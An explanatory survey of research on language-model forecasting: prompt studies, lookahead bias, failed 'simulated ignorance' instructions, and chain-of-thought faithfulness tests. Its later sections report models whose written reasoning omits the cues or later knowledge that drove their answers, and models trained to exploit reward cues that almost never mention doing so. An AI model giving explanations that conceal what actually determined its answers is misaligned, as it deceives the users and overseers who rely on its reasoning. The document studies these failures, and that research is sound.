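With a positive *a*, rescaling keeps a model's forecasts in the same order, so it cannot help the model tell likely events from unlikely ones. *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?* (2026) used this to separate the two kinds of error. Rescaling improved the Brier scores of four general models by 0.077 to 0.102, and those of three models trained for the task by only 0.001 to 0.007. After rescaling, the best trained model scored 0.171 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 scored 0.200. That gap must come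 mostly from the trained model's better judgement about which outcomes were likely.

Developers can also fit the coefficients to past forecasts. *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (2026) adds a separate correction for each of ForecastBench's nine question sources. It warns that its estimates for past questions may be optimistic, because the data used for fitting included forecasts made for the same question on other dates.

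A coefficient that works for one model may also be wrong for another. Lu found that models were typically overconfident about events they considered likely, so pushing those forecasts further from 50% would make them less accurate. Once a system rescales its forecasts, the stated reasoning no longer leads to the submitted number. For example, a model's reasoning may lead to 80% while the system reports 92% because of the formula.

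### The control prompt and its 37 variants

*Prompt Engineering Large Language Models' Forecasting Capabilities* (Schoenegger, Jones and colleagues, 2025) is the broadest test of instructions for forecasting. The team includes Philip Tetlock and Barbara Mellers, who studied what makes some people forecast better than others. The team used 100 yes/no questions from ForecastBench that resolved in December 2024, after the training cutoffs of all the models. The questions included whether Ukraine would regain control of Crimea by the end of the year and whether it would be warmer at a French weather station a week later.

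The control prompt contained only the question and a request for a forecast between 0% and 100%. Each of the other 37 added or changed an instruction. Some of these instructions came from research on language models, such as reasoning step by step, and others from research on human forecasting, such as starting from a base rate (the frequency of similar events in the past). A few prompts included incentives, such as a $100 tip or the plea "This is very important to my career."

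The researchers put every question to four models with every prompt: Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.5 Haiku, GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 405B. The models had no access to news. The researchers set the models' randomness as low as possible and obtained 14,781 of a possible 15,200 forecasts. Many of the missing forecasts were for a prompt that allowed the model to decline.

For each forecast, the researchers subtracted the control's Brier score for the same model and question. They then fitted a mixed-effects model, which they had registered in advance:

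difference = effect of prompt + effect of question + effect of model + error

The question term matters because the control may do unusually badly on one question, which makes all 37 variants look good on it. With 37 tests at the usual 5% threshold, about two would look significant even if no prompt had any effect. The researchers therefore applied the Benjamini–Hochberg correction, which limits the expected share of false positives among the results that pass.

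| Prompt | What it added | Change in Brier score | Corrected p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frequency-based reasoning | "Out of 100 similar cases, in how many would the event occur?" | −0.014 | 0.128 |
| Base rate first | Start from the historical frequency, then adjust | −0.011 | 0.253 |
| Chain of thought | Reason step by step | −0.011 | 0.253 |
| Superforecaster persona | "You are a highly accurate superforecaster" | −0.001 | 0.932 |
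| Emotional prompt | The plea about a career | +0.004 | 0.644 |
| Bayesian reasoning | Start from a prior probability and update it | +0.030 | < 0.001 |
| Propose, evaluate, select | Write five candidate answers, assess them and choose one | +0.033 | < 0.001 |

A negative change is an improvement. No improvement was statistically significant after the correction. The paper lists the p-values in this table as uncorrected and gives higher corrected ones, such as 0.774 for the frequency prompt. But that prompt's test statistic implies an uncorrected value of about 0.01, and correcting that once gives 0.128, so the paper seems to have applied the correction twice. Applying it once or twice leads to the same conclusion about each prompt.

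A simpler analysis, also registered in advance, did find significant gains for the frequency prompt, the base-rate prompt and a prompt that asked for a general principle. But it probably overstates the evidence, because it treated every forecast as independent even though all four models answered the same 100 questions.

A small benefit is still possible. The standard error of each estimate is about 0.005, so the data are compatible with anything from no gain to a gain of 0.02 from the base-rate prompt. A true gain of 0.014 would be worth having, since GPT-4 gained 0.020 from news in the system by Halawi and colleagues.

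Some of the apparent gain may come from lower forecasts rather than better reasoning. The average forecast was 45.3% with the control and 42.7% with the frequency prompt. If a third of the questions resolved Yes, as in Metaculus's spring season, lowering every forecast by 2.6 points would improve the Brier score by about 0.006. In *Can Language Models Use Forecasting Strategies?*, Pratt, Blumberg and colleagues (2024) encountered this problem when they gave superforecasters' strategies to Google's PaLM 2. The model tended to guess that events would not happen, which scores well on questions that mostly resolve No, so they also scored Yes and No events separately and averaged the two results. Even with the strategies, the model did not consistently beat the human forecasts.

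### Longer prompts and reasoning models

Forecasting systems usually combine several instructions, so Schoenegger and colleagues ran a second study with 18 longer prompts on the same questions. Some combined the more promising instructions from the first study. Others came from automatic prompt-writing tools by OpenAI and Anthropic, or from published forecasting systems. The researchers also added two OpenAI models, o1 and o1-mini, that reason at length before answering.

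Again no prompt significantly improved accuracy. The best prompt, which combined all the instructions drawn from research on people, improved the score by 0.009. In the first study, the prompts for base rates and for step-by-step reasoning had each improved the score by 0.011, but the prompt that combined them made no difference. Combining the base-rate and frequency prompts lowered the average forecast to 38.4% but improved the score by only 0.004, so lower forecasts were not necessarily better. The reasoning models scored about the same as the others.

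One prompt, written by superforecasters, made forecasts significantly worse, by 0.023. It has the model state the odds of the event, think of two or three related statements, give new odds assuming each is true, and then settle on final odds. It does not have the model consider how likely each statement is or what would happen if it were false. Without both, the odds of a strike if talks collapse are of little use for estimating the overall odds of a strike.

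### Writing out a method and carrying it out

Asking for Bayesian reasoning made forecasts worse, which is surprising because it is a sound way to forecast. For example, suppose a forecaster starts with a 20% chance of a strike, or odds of 1 to 4. The union then rejects an offer, which is three times as likely if a strike is coming as if it is not. Multiplying the odds by three gives 3 to 4, or a chance of about 43%.

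Schoenegger and colleagues suggest that the models may have produced "superficial mimicry" of this procedure. A model can write "prior 20%, updated to 43%" without having calculated anything, because such phrases are common in its training text. A model could also do the multiplication and still go wrong by counting the same evidence more than once. If it treats the rejected offer, the union leader's angry speech about it and a headline about the speech as three separate pieces of evidence, each with a ratio of three, it arrives at 87%.

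The scores fit either explanation. Forecasts with the Bayesian prompt were on average 19.9 percentage points away from 50%, compared with 13.4 for the control, so the models became bolder without becoming better informed. Boldness alone doesn't explain the scores, because the step-by-step and propose-evaluate-select prompts produced similarly bold forecasts (17.2 and 17.5 points away from 50%), yet the first slightly improved the scores and the second had the worst result of all. The second prompt's forecasts must have been on the wrong side of 50% more often or by more.

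The study scored only the final percentages, so it shows how requesting a method affected the scores, but not whether any model used that method. A model could score better with the base-rate prompt without having started from a base rate, and a worse score with the Bayesian prompt does not prove that Bayesian reasoning fails.

Two answers printed in Lu's paper show how hard it is to tell whether a model's stated reasoning produced its forecast. The question was whether US authorities would close a recall of liquid egg products by October 2024, and the prompt told the models to start with similar past cases and then adjust. OpenAI's o3 wrote that 85% of such recalls close within three months. It subtracted 7 points for delays and 3 for uncertainty, added 5 because the recall was small, and answered 80%. The smaller GPT-4o-mini also wrote that similar recalls usually end within a few months,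 but answered 30%. Both answers follow the order set by the prompt. However, the 85% figure does not appear in the question's background, and o3's arithmetic would look the same if the model had arrived at 80% before writing it. The authorities did close the recall in time, but that does not show how o3 reached its forecast.

### Tests on newer models

The prompt study has other limits. Its models date from 2024, it tested only one wording of each method, and a model without news has little evidence to apply a method to. On questions such as the one about the French temperature, nobody could do much better than 50% by reasoning alone.

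Two studies from 2026 found similar results with newer models and more information. In *Can Artificial Intelligence Forecast Treatment Effects in Economics?*, Vivalt (2026) had six models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5, predict the results of economics experiments from the researchers' published plans. With one alternative prompt, the models had to compare the experiment with a structured set of earlier studies, and with another they had to weigh several scenarios. Neither prompt systematically improved accuracy. Forecasts tended to be more accurate when the plan was longer, though longer plans may also describe more predictable experiments. The models predicted effect sizes rather than the probabilities of events, so these results may not fully apply to forecasting events.

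*LLM-SoccerArena* (Schröder, Schweisthal and colleagues, 2026) is a larger test on events, in which seven models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, forecast all 104 matches of the 2026 World Cup before kick-off. Half the prompts asked for the most likely score before the probabilities of a win, draw or loss, and the other half reversed the order. Asking for the match score first changed the Brier score by −0.0008 on average, with a 95% interval from −0.0044 to 0.0029. This is good evidence that the order hardly matters for accuracy, because the interval excludes any effect as large as the 0.023 improvement from web access. The models' probabilities had no consistent bias that a single rescaling could have corrected.

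The order did change the models' answers. When the models gave probabilities first, they predicted a drawn score 4 percentage points more often, but the average probability they gave to a draw was 0.2 points lower. Neither study tested the Bayesian or propose-evaluate-select prompts, so whether those still harm forecasts is unknown.

### Stories set in the future

Pham and Cunningham (2024) make the best-known case for story prompts in *ChatGPT Can Predict the Future when it Tells Stories*. In mid-2023 they tested ChatGPT with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, whose training text reportedly ended in September 2021, on events of 2022. Two assistants each ran every prompt 50 times. When asked directly who won the 2022 Academy Awards, the models often did worse than guessing. When asked for stories, GPT-4 correctly named Will Smith as best actor in all 100 attempts and Jessica Chastain as best actress in 42.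 Its scores for the two supporting awards fell between those. It missed the winner of best picture.

For economic data, the model was told to write a speech in which Jerome Powell, then chair of the US Federal Reserve, read out the past year's monthly figures. His inflation figures were closer to consumers' expectations in a University of Michigan survey than to actual inflation. Telling the model first that Russia had invaded Ukraine made the figures lower and less accurate, although inflation rose after the invasion. When an anonymous economist gave the figures instead of Powell, the inflation forecasts were rarely right.

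In Lu's larger test, twelve models answered 334 Metaculus questions with the same news articles, once directly and once by writing a script in which two famous forecasters look back on the event. Eleven did worse with the script. Scores worsened from 0.135 to 0.199 for o3 and from 0.180 to 0.269 for DeepSeek-V3, while Qwen3-235B improved slightly, from 0.192 to 0.187. On another 130 questions, ten of the twelve did worse with the script, and the two exceptions were both Qwen models.

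However, the two prompts differed in more than the fictional framing. The direct prompt included a page of advice and asked for careful reasoning. The story prompt asked for a script of fewer than 150 words and described its forecasters as "NEVER wrong", because without such wording the models sometimes had them sigh over a failed prediction. Some of the loss may come from the shorter answer or the odd instructions. Even so, a story is a poor choice when a model will answer a direct question.

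Refusals explain part of the earlier success. ChatGPT declined to predict the economic figures when asked directly, so any answer in a story was an improvement. The correct Oscar predictions may also come partly from training data that included the results. Pham and Cunningham tested for this with basketball results, lottery numbers and box-office figures from after the training cutoff, and the models failed on all of them. But later stages of training can add a few widely reported facts without adding lottery numbers, and Will Smith's win was among the most reported events of 2022 because he had slapped the comedian Chris Rock on stage that evening.

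## Telling a model to forget: forecasts that use knowledge the reasoning never mentions

When ChatGPT correctly named Will Smith as best actor, it may have been repeating something from its training text. Any test on past events raises the same doubt. Some researchers try to remove this doubt by telling the model to ignore everything it learned after a certain date. *Simulated Ignorance Fails* tested this instruction on nine models in January 2026. The models' written reasoning almost never mentioned later events, but their forecasts still seemed to benefit from knowledge of them.

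### How outcomes leak into tests on past events

A forecast about the future can take months or years to score. Backtesting gives immediate results, because the model forecasts questions that have already resolved as if from an earlier date. Questions that resolved after the model's knowledge cutoff are the safest, but new models have few of these. A fair comparison of several models needs questions that resolved after all their cutoffs, which leaves even fewer. Older questions are plentiful, but their outcomes can leak into the test through the model's training data.

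A model can sometimes deduce the answer to a question from its inclusion in a backtest. Paleka and colleagues give the example of a question from 2021 on whether Queen Elizabeth would live to be 100. She would have turned 100 in 2026, so a model that recognised it was being backtested in 2025 could deduce that the answer was No, because nobody could have confirmed a Yes by then. They estimate that at least 3.8% of the questions in Halawi and colleagues' test had resolved early in a way that made forecasting unnecessary.

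Search results are a larger source of leaks. Many backtests rely on search engines' date filters to exclude pages published after a chosen date. *Temporal Leakage in Search-Engine Date-Filtered Web Retrieval* (El Lahib, Xia and colleagues, 2026) tested these filters on Google and DuckDuckGo with about 390 resolved Metaculus questions. For 71% of the questions on Google and 81% on DuckDuckGo, at least one page contained major evidence from after the question opened. At least one page gave the answer outright for 41% of the questions on Google and 55% on DuckDuckGo.

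A page can keep its original date while its contents change. One missile database first appeared in 2017 but listed launches up to 2023. An article from 2016 listed a related story about a launch in December 2023. Other pages gave a wrong date for their last update. Omissions can also be informative. A CNN timeline of conflict between the United States and Iran ran to 2025 without listing a war, which almost settled a question about whether there would be one by 2024.

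El Lahib and colleagues measured how leaks affect forecasts by giving gpt-oss-120b different sets of pages for 93 questions from 2025. Its Brier score was 0.244 with no pages, 0.242 with pages free of later information, and 0.108 with the pages that leaked most. The researchers had selected questions for which the search returned the answer, so leaks would improve the score less in an ordinary backtest. *Hindcast* avoids leaks by searching a frozen copy of Reddit and showing the model only posts from before the forecast date.

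A frozen archive cannot prevent lookahead bias from the model's own training text. Sarkar and Vafa (2024), in *Lookahead Bias in Pretrained Language Models*, give this bias an exact definition. They divide an outcome into the part that someone could have predicted from the information available at the time and an unpredictable remainder, ε. A forecast has lookahead bias if

Cov(forecast, ε) ≠ 0.

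The covariance is zero for any forecast that uses only information available at the time, so a model whose forecasts are correlated with ε must be using later information. Sarkar and Vafa tested for this with events that nobody could have predicted. They gave a model transcripts of company earnings calls from autumn 2019 and asked it to list the risks for 2020. The term "COVID-19", which did not yet exist, appeared in 6.8% of the answers. A model also picked the winners of very close US House elections with 70–80% accuracy from biographies of the candidates. Removing company names from the transcripts did little to prevent the use of later information, because the model could still identify 70% of the companies.

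In *Detecting Lookahead Bias in LLM Forecasts*, Gao, Jiang and Yan (2025) measured how much a model remembered about share prices. They gave Llama-3.3-70B only a company's name, its ticker symbol and a date, and asked whether the price had gone up or down, with "unknown" as a third option. For Kodak on 29 July 2020, when the shares soared after news of a government loan, the model gave "up" a probability of about 0.9999. Across all companies, the combined probability of "up" and "down" fell almost to zero for dates after the model's cutoff in December 2023. Before the cutoff, the model's judgements of news headlines predicted returns better for the companies and dates it remembered more strongly.

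A model's failure to recall an outcome is harder to interpret. *Evaluating LLM Trading Agents* (2026) points out that the model may still have the outcome stored even if one prompt fails to elicit it.

### Simulated and true ignorance

A model is in true ignorance of an outcome if its training ended before the event. In simulated ignorance, the model's training data may include the outcome, but researchers prompt the model to use only information from before a certain date. If simulated ignorance worked as well as true ignorance, researchers could test any new model on thousands of old questions. They could instead train models only on data from before a certain date, but this would not show how well an existing commercial model forecasts.

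Models follow instructions to forget fairly well when the question is directly about the thing they should forget. *Can Prompts Rewind Time for LLMs?* (2025) found that three models changed their answers as intended on about 82.5% of questions about facts, such as who was president on an earlier date, but on only 19.2% of questions where the forbidden knowledge affected the answer indirectly. For example, a model told to use nothing after 2018 should say that the Tokyo Olympics would take place in 2020, because it should ignore the pandemic that delayed them to 2021. Most forecasting questions are of this indirect kind.

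Reasoning has had mixed effects on this indirect forgetting. In the same tests, DeepSeek-R1, which was trained to reason at length, succeeded on 72% of the indirect questions, compared with 15% for DeepSeek-V3, which was not. But Asai, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Be Constrained to the Past?*, found that asking GPT-4o to think step by step lowered its success rate from 50% to 25%. They suspect that the extra reasoning brought up facts from after the cutoff. The success rate rose to 66% when the model first restated its cutoff and then recalled relevant facts from before it. *Teaching Large Language Models When Not to Know* (2026) reports that training models to check dates works better than prompting does.

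In *Fake Date Tests*, Eliseev and Seleznev (2026) tested simulated ignorance on economic forecasts. In one example, they prompted the model Kimi-K2 to forecast the US Federal Reserve's interest rate for 15 May 2006 using no knowledge from after May 2002, apart from some economic figures for spring 2005 that the prompt supplied. The model's forecast was 5.0%, which was the actual rate that day, and its stated reasoning was that the central bank had usually raised rates in similar conditions in the 1990s.

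That could be good judgement or luck, so Eliseev and Seleznev reran the prompts with a false current date far beyond the model's release, keeping the supplied figures and the knowledge limit the same. They argue that a model ignoring later knowledge should give the same range of forecasts either way, and none of the models they tested did. The test is not quite conclusive, because a forecaster might reasonably rely less on the habits of the 1990s when the date is decades later. Lopez-Lira, Tang and Zhu (2025) also found in *The Memorization Problem* that instructions did not stop models from recalling exact economic figures.

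### Nine models on either side of their cutoffs

*Simulated Ignorance Fails*, by the same five researchers who checked the search filters, compares simulated ignorance with true ignorance. They took 477 yes/no questions from Metaculus tournaments. Of these, 201 had resolved before April 2024, the earliest training cutoff among the nine models, and 276 had resolved after January 2025, the latest cutoff. They relied on developers' reported cutoffs, which can differ from the models' effective cutoffs.

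Each model forecast each question three times under each of four conditions. It answered either directly or after step-by-step reasoning, and either with or without an instruction to use only knowledge from before 1 January 2023. With the instruction, the earlier questions test simulated ignorance and the later ones true ignorance. The gap between the two is

Δ = (mean Brier score on later questions) − (mean Brier score on earlier questions).

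If the instruction worked and both sets were equally hard, Δ would be about zero. It was positive for all nine models, meaning they forecast better when they might have learned the outcome.

To see how much the instruction had achieved, the researchers compared this gap with the one that existed without it. Let *P* be the score on earlier questions without the instruction, *S* the score on the same questions with it, and *T* the score on later questions. The share of the gap that the instruction closed is

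(*S* − *P*) / (*T* − *P*).

For direct answers, the researchers report that the instruction closed 48% of the gap and left 52%. The scores in the paper's opening figure do not match this: they are 0.11 for *P*, 0.13 for *S* and 0.26 for *T*, which would mean that the instruction closed only 13%. Numbers elsewhere in the paper fit the reported percentages better. The remaining gap averaged 0.071 (0.086 for the three models the paper classes as reasoning models and 0.064 for the other six), and average scores were 0.11 on earlier questions and 0.24 on later ones.

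| | Opening figure | Implied by the other results |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier questions, no instruction (*P*) | 0.11 | 0.11 |
| Earlier questions, with instruction (*S*) | 0.13 | about 0.17 |
| Later questions (*T*) | 0.26 | 0.24 |
| Share of the gap remaining | 87% | about 55% |

The second column is close to the reported 52%, given the rounding. The figure may describe only some of the data or an earlier version of the results. It makes the instruction look much less effective than it was.

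The instruction closed 91% of the gap on business questions but 33% on politics and geopolitics. The researchers suggest that heavy news coverage fixes the outcomes of elections and wars more firmly in a model's weights. The lower figure for politics could also partly reflect a difference in difficulty between the earlier and later questions on that subject.

### Whether the later questions were harder

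People found the two sets about equally hard. Metaculus forecasters' predictions from the first two weeks of each question scored 0.232 on the earlier set and 0.243 on the later one. The paper compares this difference of 0.011 with a gap of 0.13 for the models, but 0.13 appears to be the gap without the instruction. The gap of about 0.07 that remains with the instruction is a fairer comparison, and it is still more than six times the human difference.

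But the human scores cannot correct for the model's longer forecasting horizon on the later questions. A model that used only knowledge from before 2023 would be forecasting at most 15 months ahead on the earlier questions and at least two years ahead on the later ones, so it would probably do worse on the later set even if nothing leaked. The human forecasters did not have this disadvantage because they could use current news.

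A comparison on questions from the last three months of 2024 avoids this problem. DeepSeek-V3.2 had a reported cutoff at about the end of that period, while GPT-5.1's was in September, before it began. DeepSeek-V3.2 did better, scoring 0.136 against GPT-5.1's 0.204. Both answered the same questions, so neither difficulty nor the distance from 2023 can explain the difference. DeepSeek-V3.2 was not the better forecaster in general, since it did slightly worse than GPT-5.1 on questions from after both cutoffs (0.23 against 0.21). This is the best evidence in the paper that later knowledge improved the forecasts, though it comes from a single pair of models and has no margin of error.

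DeepSeek-V3.2's training text also gave it fresher background on late 2024, which could have improved its forecasts even if it had not memorized any outcomes. Zhang and Stadie (2026), in *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting*, show that this kind of advantage can closely resemble a leak. They scored five leading models only on questions that resolved at least 30 days after each model's cutoff, so that no outcome could be in the training data. Four of the five still did better on the earlier half of their questions, relative to human crowd forecasts, by up to 0.061. They also prove that researchers cannot distinguish memorized outcomes from fresher background using forecasts and outcomes alone, however many questions they collect.

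The instruction to simulate ignorance excluded all knowledge from after 2022, both background and outcomes, so a model that used either was not following it. This weakens the objection as applied to simulated ignorance, but the objection does count against the stronger claim that the models had memorised the answers.

A sudden change at the cutoff would be better evidence for that claim, because background knowledge should go out of date gradually. In *Simulated Ignorance Fails*, GPT-5.1's score worsened by about 0.13 at its cutoff and DeepSeek-V3.2's by about 0.17. Zhang and Stadie looked for such jumps in four other models by comparing them with models that had later cutoffs, and found no significant jump at any model's own cutoff. A separate comparison with earlier OpenAI models found a jump of 0.078 for GPT-5.5. Their tests could have missed jumps smaller than 0.05 to 0.11, but would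 probably have detected any as large as 0.13. The jumps for GPT-5.1 and DeepSeek-V3.2 come from quarterly averages and may partly reflect which questions fell in each quarter.

Zhang and Stadie also created a leak deliberately. They further trained two copies of a Qwen model on the same text, except that invented news reports about forecasting questions stated the outcomes for one copy and omitted them for the other. The copy given the outcomes had a Brier score 0.063 better on questions with 64 reports each and about 0.01 better on questions with one. The copies did equally well on questions with no reports. Training on reported outcomes, even in a single document, can therefore improve a model's apparent forecasts.

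### What the reasoning left out

One way to look for a leak is to search the model's reasoning for information that became available only after the cutoff date in the instruction. *Simulated Ignorance Fails* used GPT-4o to check the step-by-step answers to the earlier questions for such information and for contradictions. Human readers checked 36 of these answers and agreed with GPT-4o 94% of the time on both points.

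| Models | Traces with no later information | Gap, direct answers | Gap, reasoned answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three reasoning models | 98.8% | 0.086 | 0.097 |
| Six other models | 98.2% | 0.064 | 0.067 |

Almost every trace appeared to follow the instruction, but the gap remained and was slightly larger when the models wrote out their reasoning. Knowing the outcome can improve a forecast's Brier score by at most 1, so the 1.2% of reasoning models' traces that mentioned later information could explain at most 0.012 of those models' 0.097 gap. If later knowledge caused most of the gap, most of its effect was on forecasts whose reasoning did not mention it.

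Later knowledge can have a large effect without making the forecast look suspicious. Zhang and Stadie describe a partial leak as one that moves the honest forecast *h* a fraction *w* of the way towards the outcome *o*:

*f* = (1 − *w*)*h* + *wo*

This improves the Brier score by (*h* − *o*)² × *w*(2 − *w*). Suppose a model's honest forecast is 40% for an event that then happens. A leak with *w* = 0.5 moves the forecast to 70% and improves the score from 0.36 to 0.09, which is 75% of the gain from knowing the outcome for certain. The model could give the same arguments for 70% as for 40%, and a reader would see nothing unusual in either case.

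The individual examples in *Simulated Ignorance Fails* are harder to interpret than the averages. When asked whether Russia and Ukraine would have a lasting ceasefire by January 2024, Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote that such ceasefires are rare, suggested 10–20% as a starting point, and then answered 4%. There was no ceasefire. Knowledge of the outcome might have lowered the forecast, but a well-informed person in early 2023 might also have said 4%.

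When asked whether any country would join NATO in 2023, Gemini 2.5 Flash answered 100% and wrote that the Turkish and Hungarian parliaments had ratified the accession. This reasoning violates the instruction to forget, but it is probably more faithful than reasoning that left out the ratifications would have been, because it includes the facts that made the model certain.

The paper contrasts the first example with a question about an Israeli–Lebanese ceasefire by 1 January 2025. Gemini 2.5 Pro answered 45%, which the paper presents as true ignorance. However, the deadline was no later than the model's reported cutoff of January 2025, and the model's reasoning cites a report from November 2024.

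Zhang, Chen and Stadie (2026), in *All Leaks Count, Some Count More*, split each explanation into separate claims, looked up when each became public, and estimated its influence by having the model forecast again with different subsets of the claims. When three models were told to respect the date, leaked claims made up 1.0–5.2% of the total influence. On questions from after the models' cutoffs, the figure was 0.2–0.6%, mostly from invented claims that happened to carry later dates.

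Having the models review and correct their own reasoning reduced the leaked share for Qwen3.5-35B from 5.2% to 1.6%. Its average Brier score hardly changed, going from 0.195 to 0.201. The leaked claims may have contributed little to accuracy, or the model may have kept using the same knowledge after removing the claims from its reasoning. This audit could not detect such use because it covers only what a model writes.

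*Simulated Ignorance Fails* suggests that the gap is larger in reasoning models because reinforcement learning rewards both correct answers and reasoning that follows instructions, which teaches models to build acceptable arguments for answers they already have. Testing this would require comparing the same model before and after such training, which the experiment does not do. Its two groups of models also differ in developer and size, and a larger model may have stored more outcomes. The grouping is also doubtful, since OpenAI released the two gpt-oss models as reasoning models but the paper counts them among the others. The difference between 98.8% and 98.2% clean traces is too small to show that reasoning models hide more.

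If later knowledge caused at least part of the gap, the experiment supports the narrower conclusion that a trace can omit knowledge that improved the forecast. The gap is an average over many questions, so it doesn't identify which traces did this. The written arguments may still have affected the forecasts, since a model that knows an outcome could choose arguments that favour it, and those arguments could then determine the number. The instruction also discouraged the models from mentioning later facts, which an ordinary forecasting prompt does not do. A direct test would compare the reasoning of two models that differ only in whether they had been trained on text reporting the outcome. Zhang and Stadie's two Qwen models differ in almost exactly this way, but they gave their forecasts as probabilities of "Yes" and "No" and wrote no reasoning.

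## Removing and adding evidence: does the written reasoning change with the forecast?

Changing one item in the prompt, such as the market price in the invented central bank example, shows whether that item affects the forecast, and a reader can then check whether the stated reasoning mentions it. This requires more than one answer. Pres, Li and colleagues (2026) make the same point in *Position* about models that lean towards whatever the user believes, since each response may look coherent alone and the pattern appears only when someone compares several.

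In July 2026 Sarfati and colleagues applied this method to forecasts by removing and adding news articles. Other researchers had developed the method on exam questions, and their disputes affect how to interpret the forecasting results.

### Cues in exam questions

Turpin and colleagues introduced the method in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023). They gave models prompts containing cues towards a particular answer, such as a remark that an expert favoured it. The cues changed the models' answers, but the models did not mention the cues in their explanations.

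Chen, Benton and colleagues turned this into a widely used test in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025). They took multiple-choice questions from two collections, MMLU (exam questions in 57 subjects) and GPQA (graduate-level science), and inserted one of six kinds of cue. One cue gave the user's or a professor's opinion, and another was a piece of code that appeared to reveal the marking scheme. If a model switched to the cued option, the researchers checked whether its reasoning acknowledged the cue:

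acknowledgement rate = (switched answers whose reasoning acknowledges the cue) / (all switched answers)

When Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet used a cue in the prompt to reach its answer, its written reasoning mentioned the cue 25% of the time. The figure for DeepSeek-R1 was 39%. When reinforcement learning rewarded models for exploiting such cues, they mentioned doing so less than 2% of the time.

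Some switches happen by chance. *Inference-Time-Compute*, a research note from early 2025, found that models changed their answers on about 1–5% of questions because of randomness or small differences in the prompt. Suppose 12% of answers switch to the cued option when the cue is present, and 2% would have done so anyway. One switch in six would then be unrelated to the cue, and a perfectly faithful model would score only 83%. Chen and colleagues corrected their rates for such switches. *Inference-Time-Compute* also found that models trained to reason at length acknowledged cues more often. A reasoning version of Google's Gemini did so 54% of the time, compared with 14% for the ordinary version.

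Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, tested many more models, running twelve open-weight reasoning models on 498 questions for a total of 41,832 runs. The share of cues that models acknowledged ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, and larger models did not consistently acknowledge more. Models acknowledged 79.4% of the cues presented as coming from unauthorised access to the answers, but only 35.5% of those presented as the model's own earlier choice.

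*Hint based CoT faithfulness evals still mostly work*, a 2026 post from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, found that all thirty models it covered still sometimes followed incorrect cues ("CoT" is short for chain of thought). The models included Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 models. Anthropic had reported that its recent models hardly used such cues any more, which would make the test useless. The GPT-5.6 models were among those that followed the cues most, and their stated reasoning rarely mentioned this. However, the newest commercial models show users only a summary of their reasoning, which may leave out a cue that the full text mentioned.

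All thirty models were also more likely to acknowledge a cue that pointed to a wrong answer than one that pointed to the right answer. The median gap was 34 percentage points, but it fell to 19 after the researchers removed questions that a model sometimes answered correctly without any cue.

### Mentioning a cue and relying on it

DeepSeek-R1's rate of acknowledging the cue was 39% in Chen and colleagues' test but 74.8% in Young's. Young's cues were more explicit, and the model may have changed between the tests, but the rate also depends on the judge, a language model that reads the reasoning and decides whether it acknowledges the cue. Redwood's test used Claude Opus 4.8 as the judge and also found a rate much higher than 39%. When the older Claude 3 Opus judged the same texts, the rate was close to 39%.

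*Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure* (Young, 2026) uses three methods to classify the same 10,276 switched answers. The first searches the reasoning for key phrases such as "the professor suggested". The second runs the same search, then passes texts without such a phrase to a panel of three language models. In the third, Claude Sonnet 4 decides whether the cue was a reason for the answer.

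| Method | All cues | Professor's opinion | Marking scheme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Key phrases | 74.4% | 96.8% | 79.8% |
| Key phrases and panel | 82.6% | 97.3% | 80.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 69.7% | 53.9% | 77.7% |

Nearly all the reasoning in the second column mentions the professor, but Claude classified only about half of it as relying on the professor's opinion. The choice of method also changes which models look most faithful. Alibaba's Qwen3.5-27B ranked first with the key phrases and panel, and seventh with Claude.

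The stricter standard is closer to the definition of faithfulness, because a reader cannot learn from a passing mention that the cue decided the answer. But the judge must then infer from the text what caused the answer, and the test is needed because the text may be misleading about that.

Using a rough keyword search, Young found acknowledgements in about 87.5% of the reasoning texts but only 28.6% of the final answers that users read. For gpt-oss-120b, the model that Mantic trained to forecast, the figures were 93.0% and 0.0%. Someone who reads only the short rationale published with a forecast could therefore miss an influence that the full reasoning mentions.

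Newer versions of the test remove some sources of error. *CRoS* (2026) uses open-ended questions that the model answers correctly without a cue, then adds a cue for a specific wrong answer, which the model is unlikely to reach by guessing.

### Unmentioned cues that act through the text

Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, object that these tests count an incomplete explanation as unfaithful. A short explanation cannot list everything that affects a model's answer, so it may omit a cue and still describe reasoning the model used.

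They tested this by separating two routes by which a cue can affect an answer. Let *x* be the prompt without the cue and *c* the reasoning the model writes for it, and let *x*ₕ and *c*ₕ be the prompt and reasoning with the cue. If *p* is the probability of the cued answer, then

direct effect = *p*(*x*ₕ, *c*) − *p*(*x*, *c*)

indirect effect = *p*(*x*, *c*ₕ) − *p*(*x*, *c*).

The direct effect is the change in the cued answer's probability when the cue is added but the original reasoning is kept. The indirect effect is the change when the cue is left out but the original reasoning is replaced with what the model wrote after seeing the cue. For example, if the probability were 20% with neither the cue nor the new reasoning, 35% with only the cue and 45% with only the new reasoning, the direct effect would be 15 percentage points and the indirect effect would be 25.

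The indirect effect of a professor's opinion was clearly above zero in all three small models on all three sets of questions, so the written reasoning helped to produce the answer even though it never mentioned the professor. *Unfaithful chain of thought as nudged reasoning* suggests that the professor goes unmentioned because sentences in a chain of thought mostly serve to get the model to an answer, and mentioning the cue may not help with that.

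Zaman and Srivastava also found that, on nearly 90% of questions, Google's small Gemma model mentioned the professor in at least one of 16 attempts. They take this as a sign that single explanations are merely incomplete. But a model that mentioned the professor at random on only 13% of attempts would reach 89%, since 1 − 0.87¹⁶ ≈ 0.89, and somebody using a forecast usually reads only one explanation. For two other kinds of cue, extra attempts made little difference. Their judge was also weak, with a precision of 36% and a recall of 31%, though their comparisons with other measures of faithfulness still held when they kept only texts that contained no words from the cue.

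The objection shows that an omission does not make the rest of an explanation false, but that is less reassuring to someone acting on a forecast. In the invented central bank example, even if the arguments about inflation helped turn the market price into a forecast, the reader would still not know to watch the price.

### Removing one article at a time

Sarfati and colleagues tested Eternis-Forecaster 8B, which gives a short written answer to each question and a probability that the answer is correct. Its prompts usually contain several news articles.

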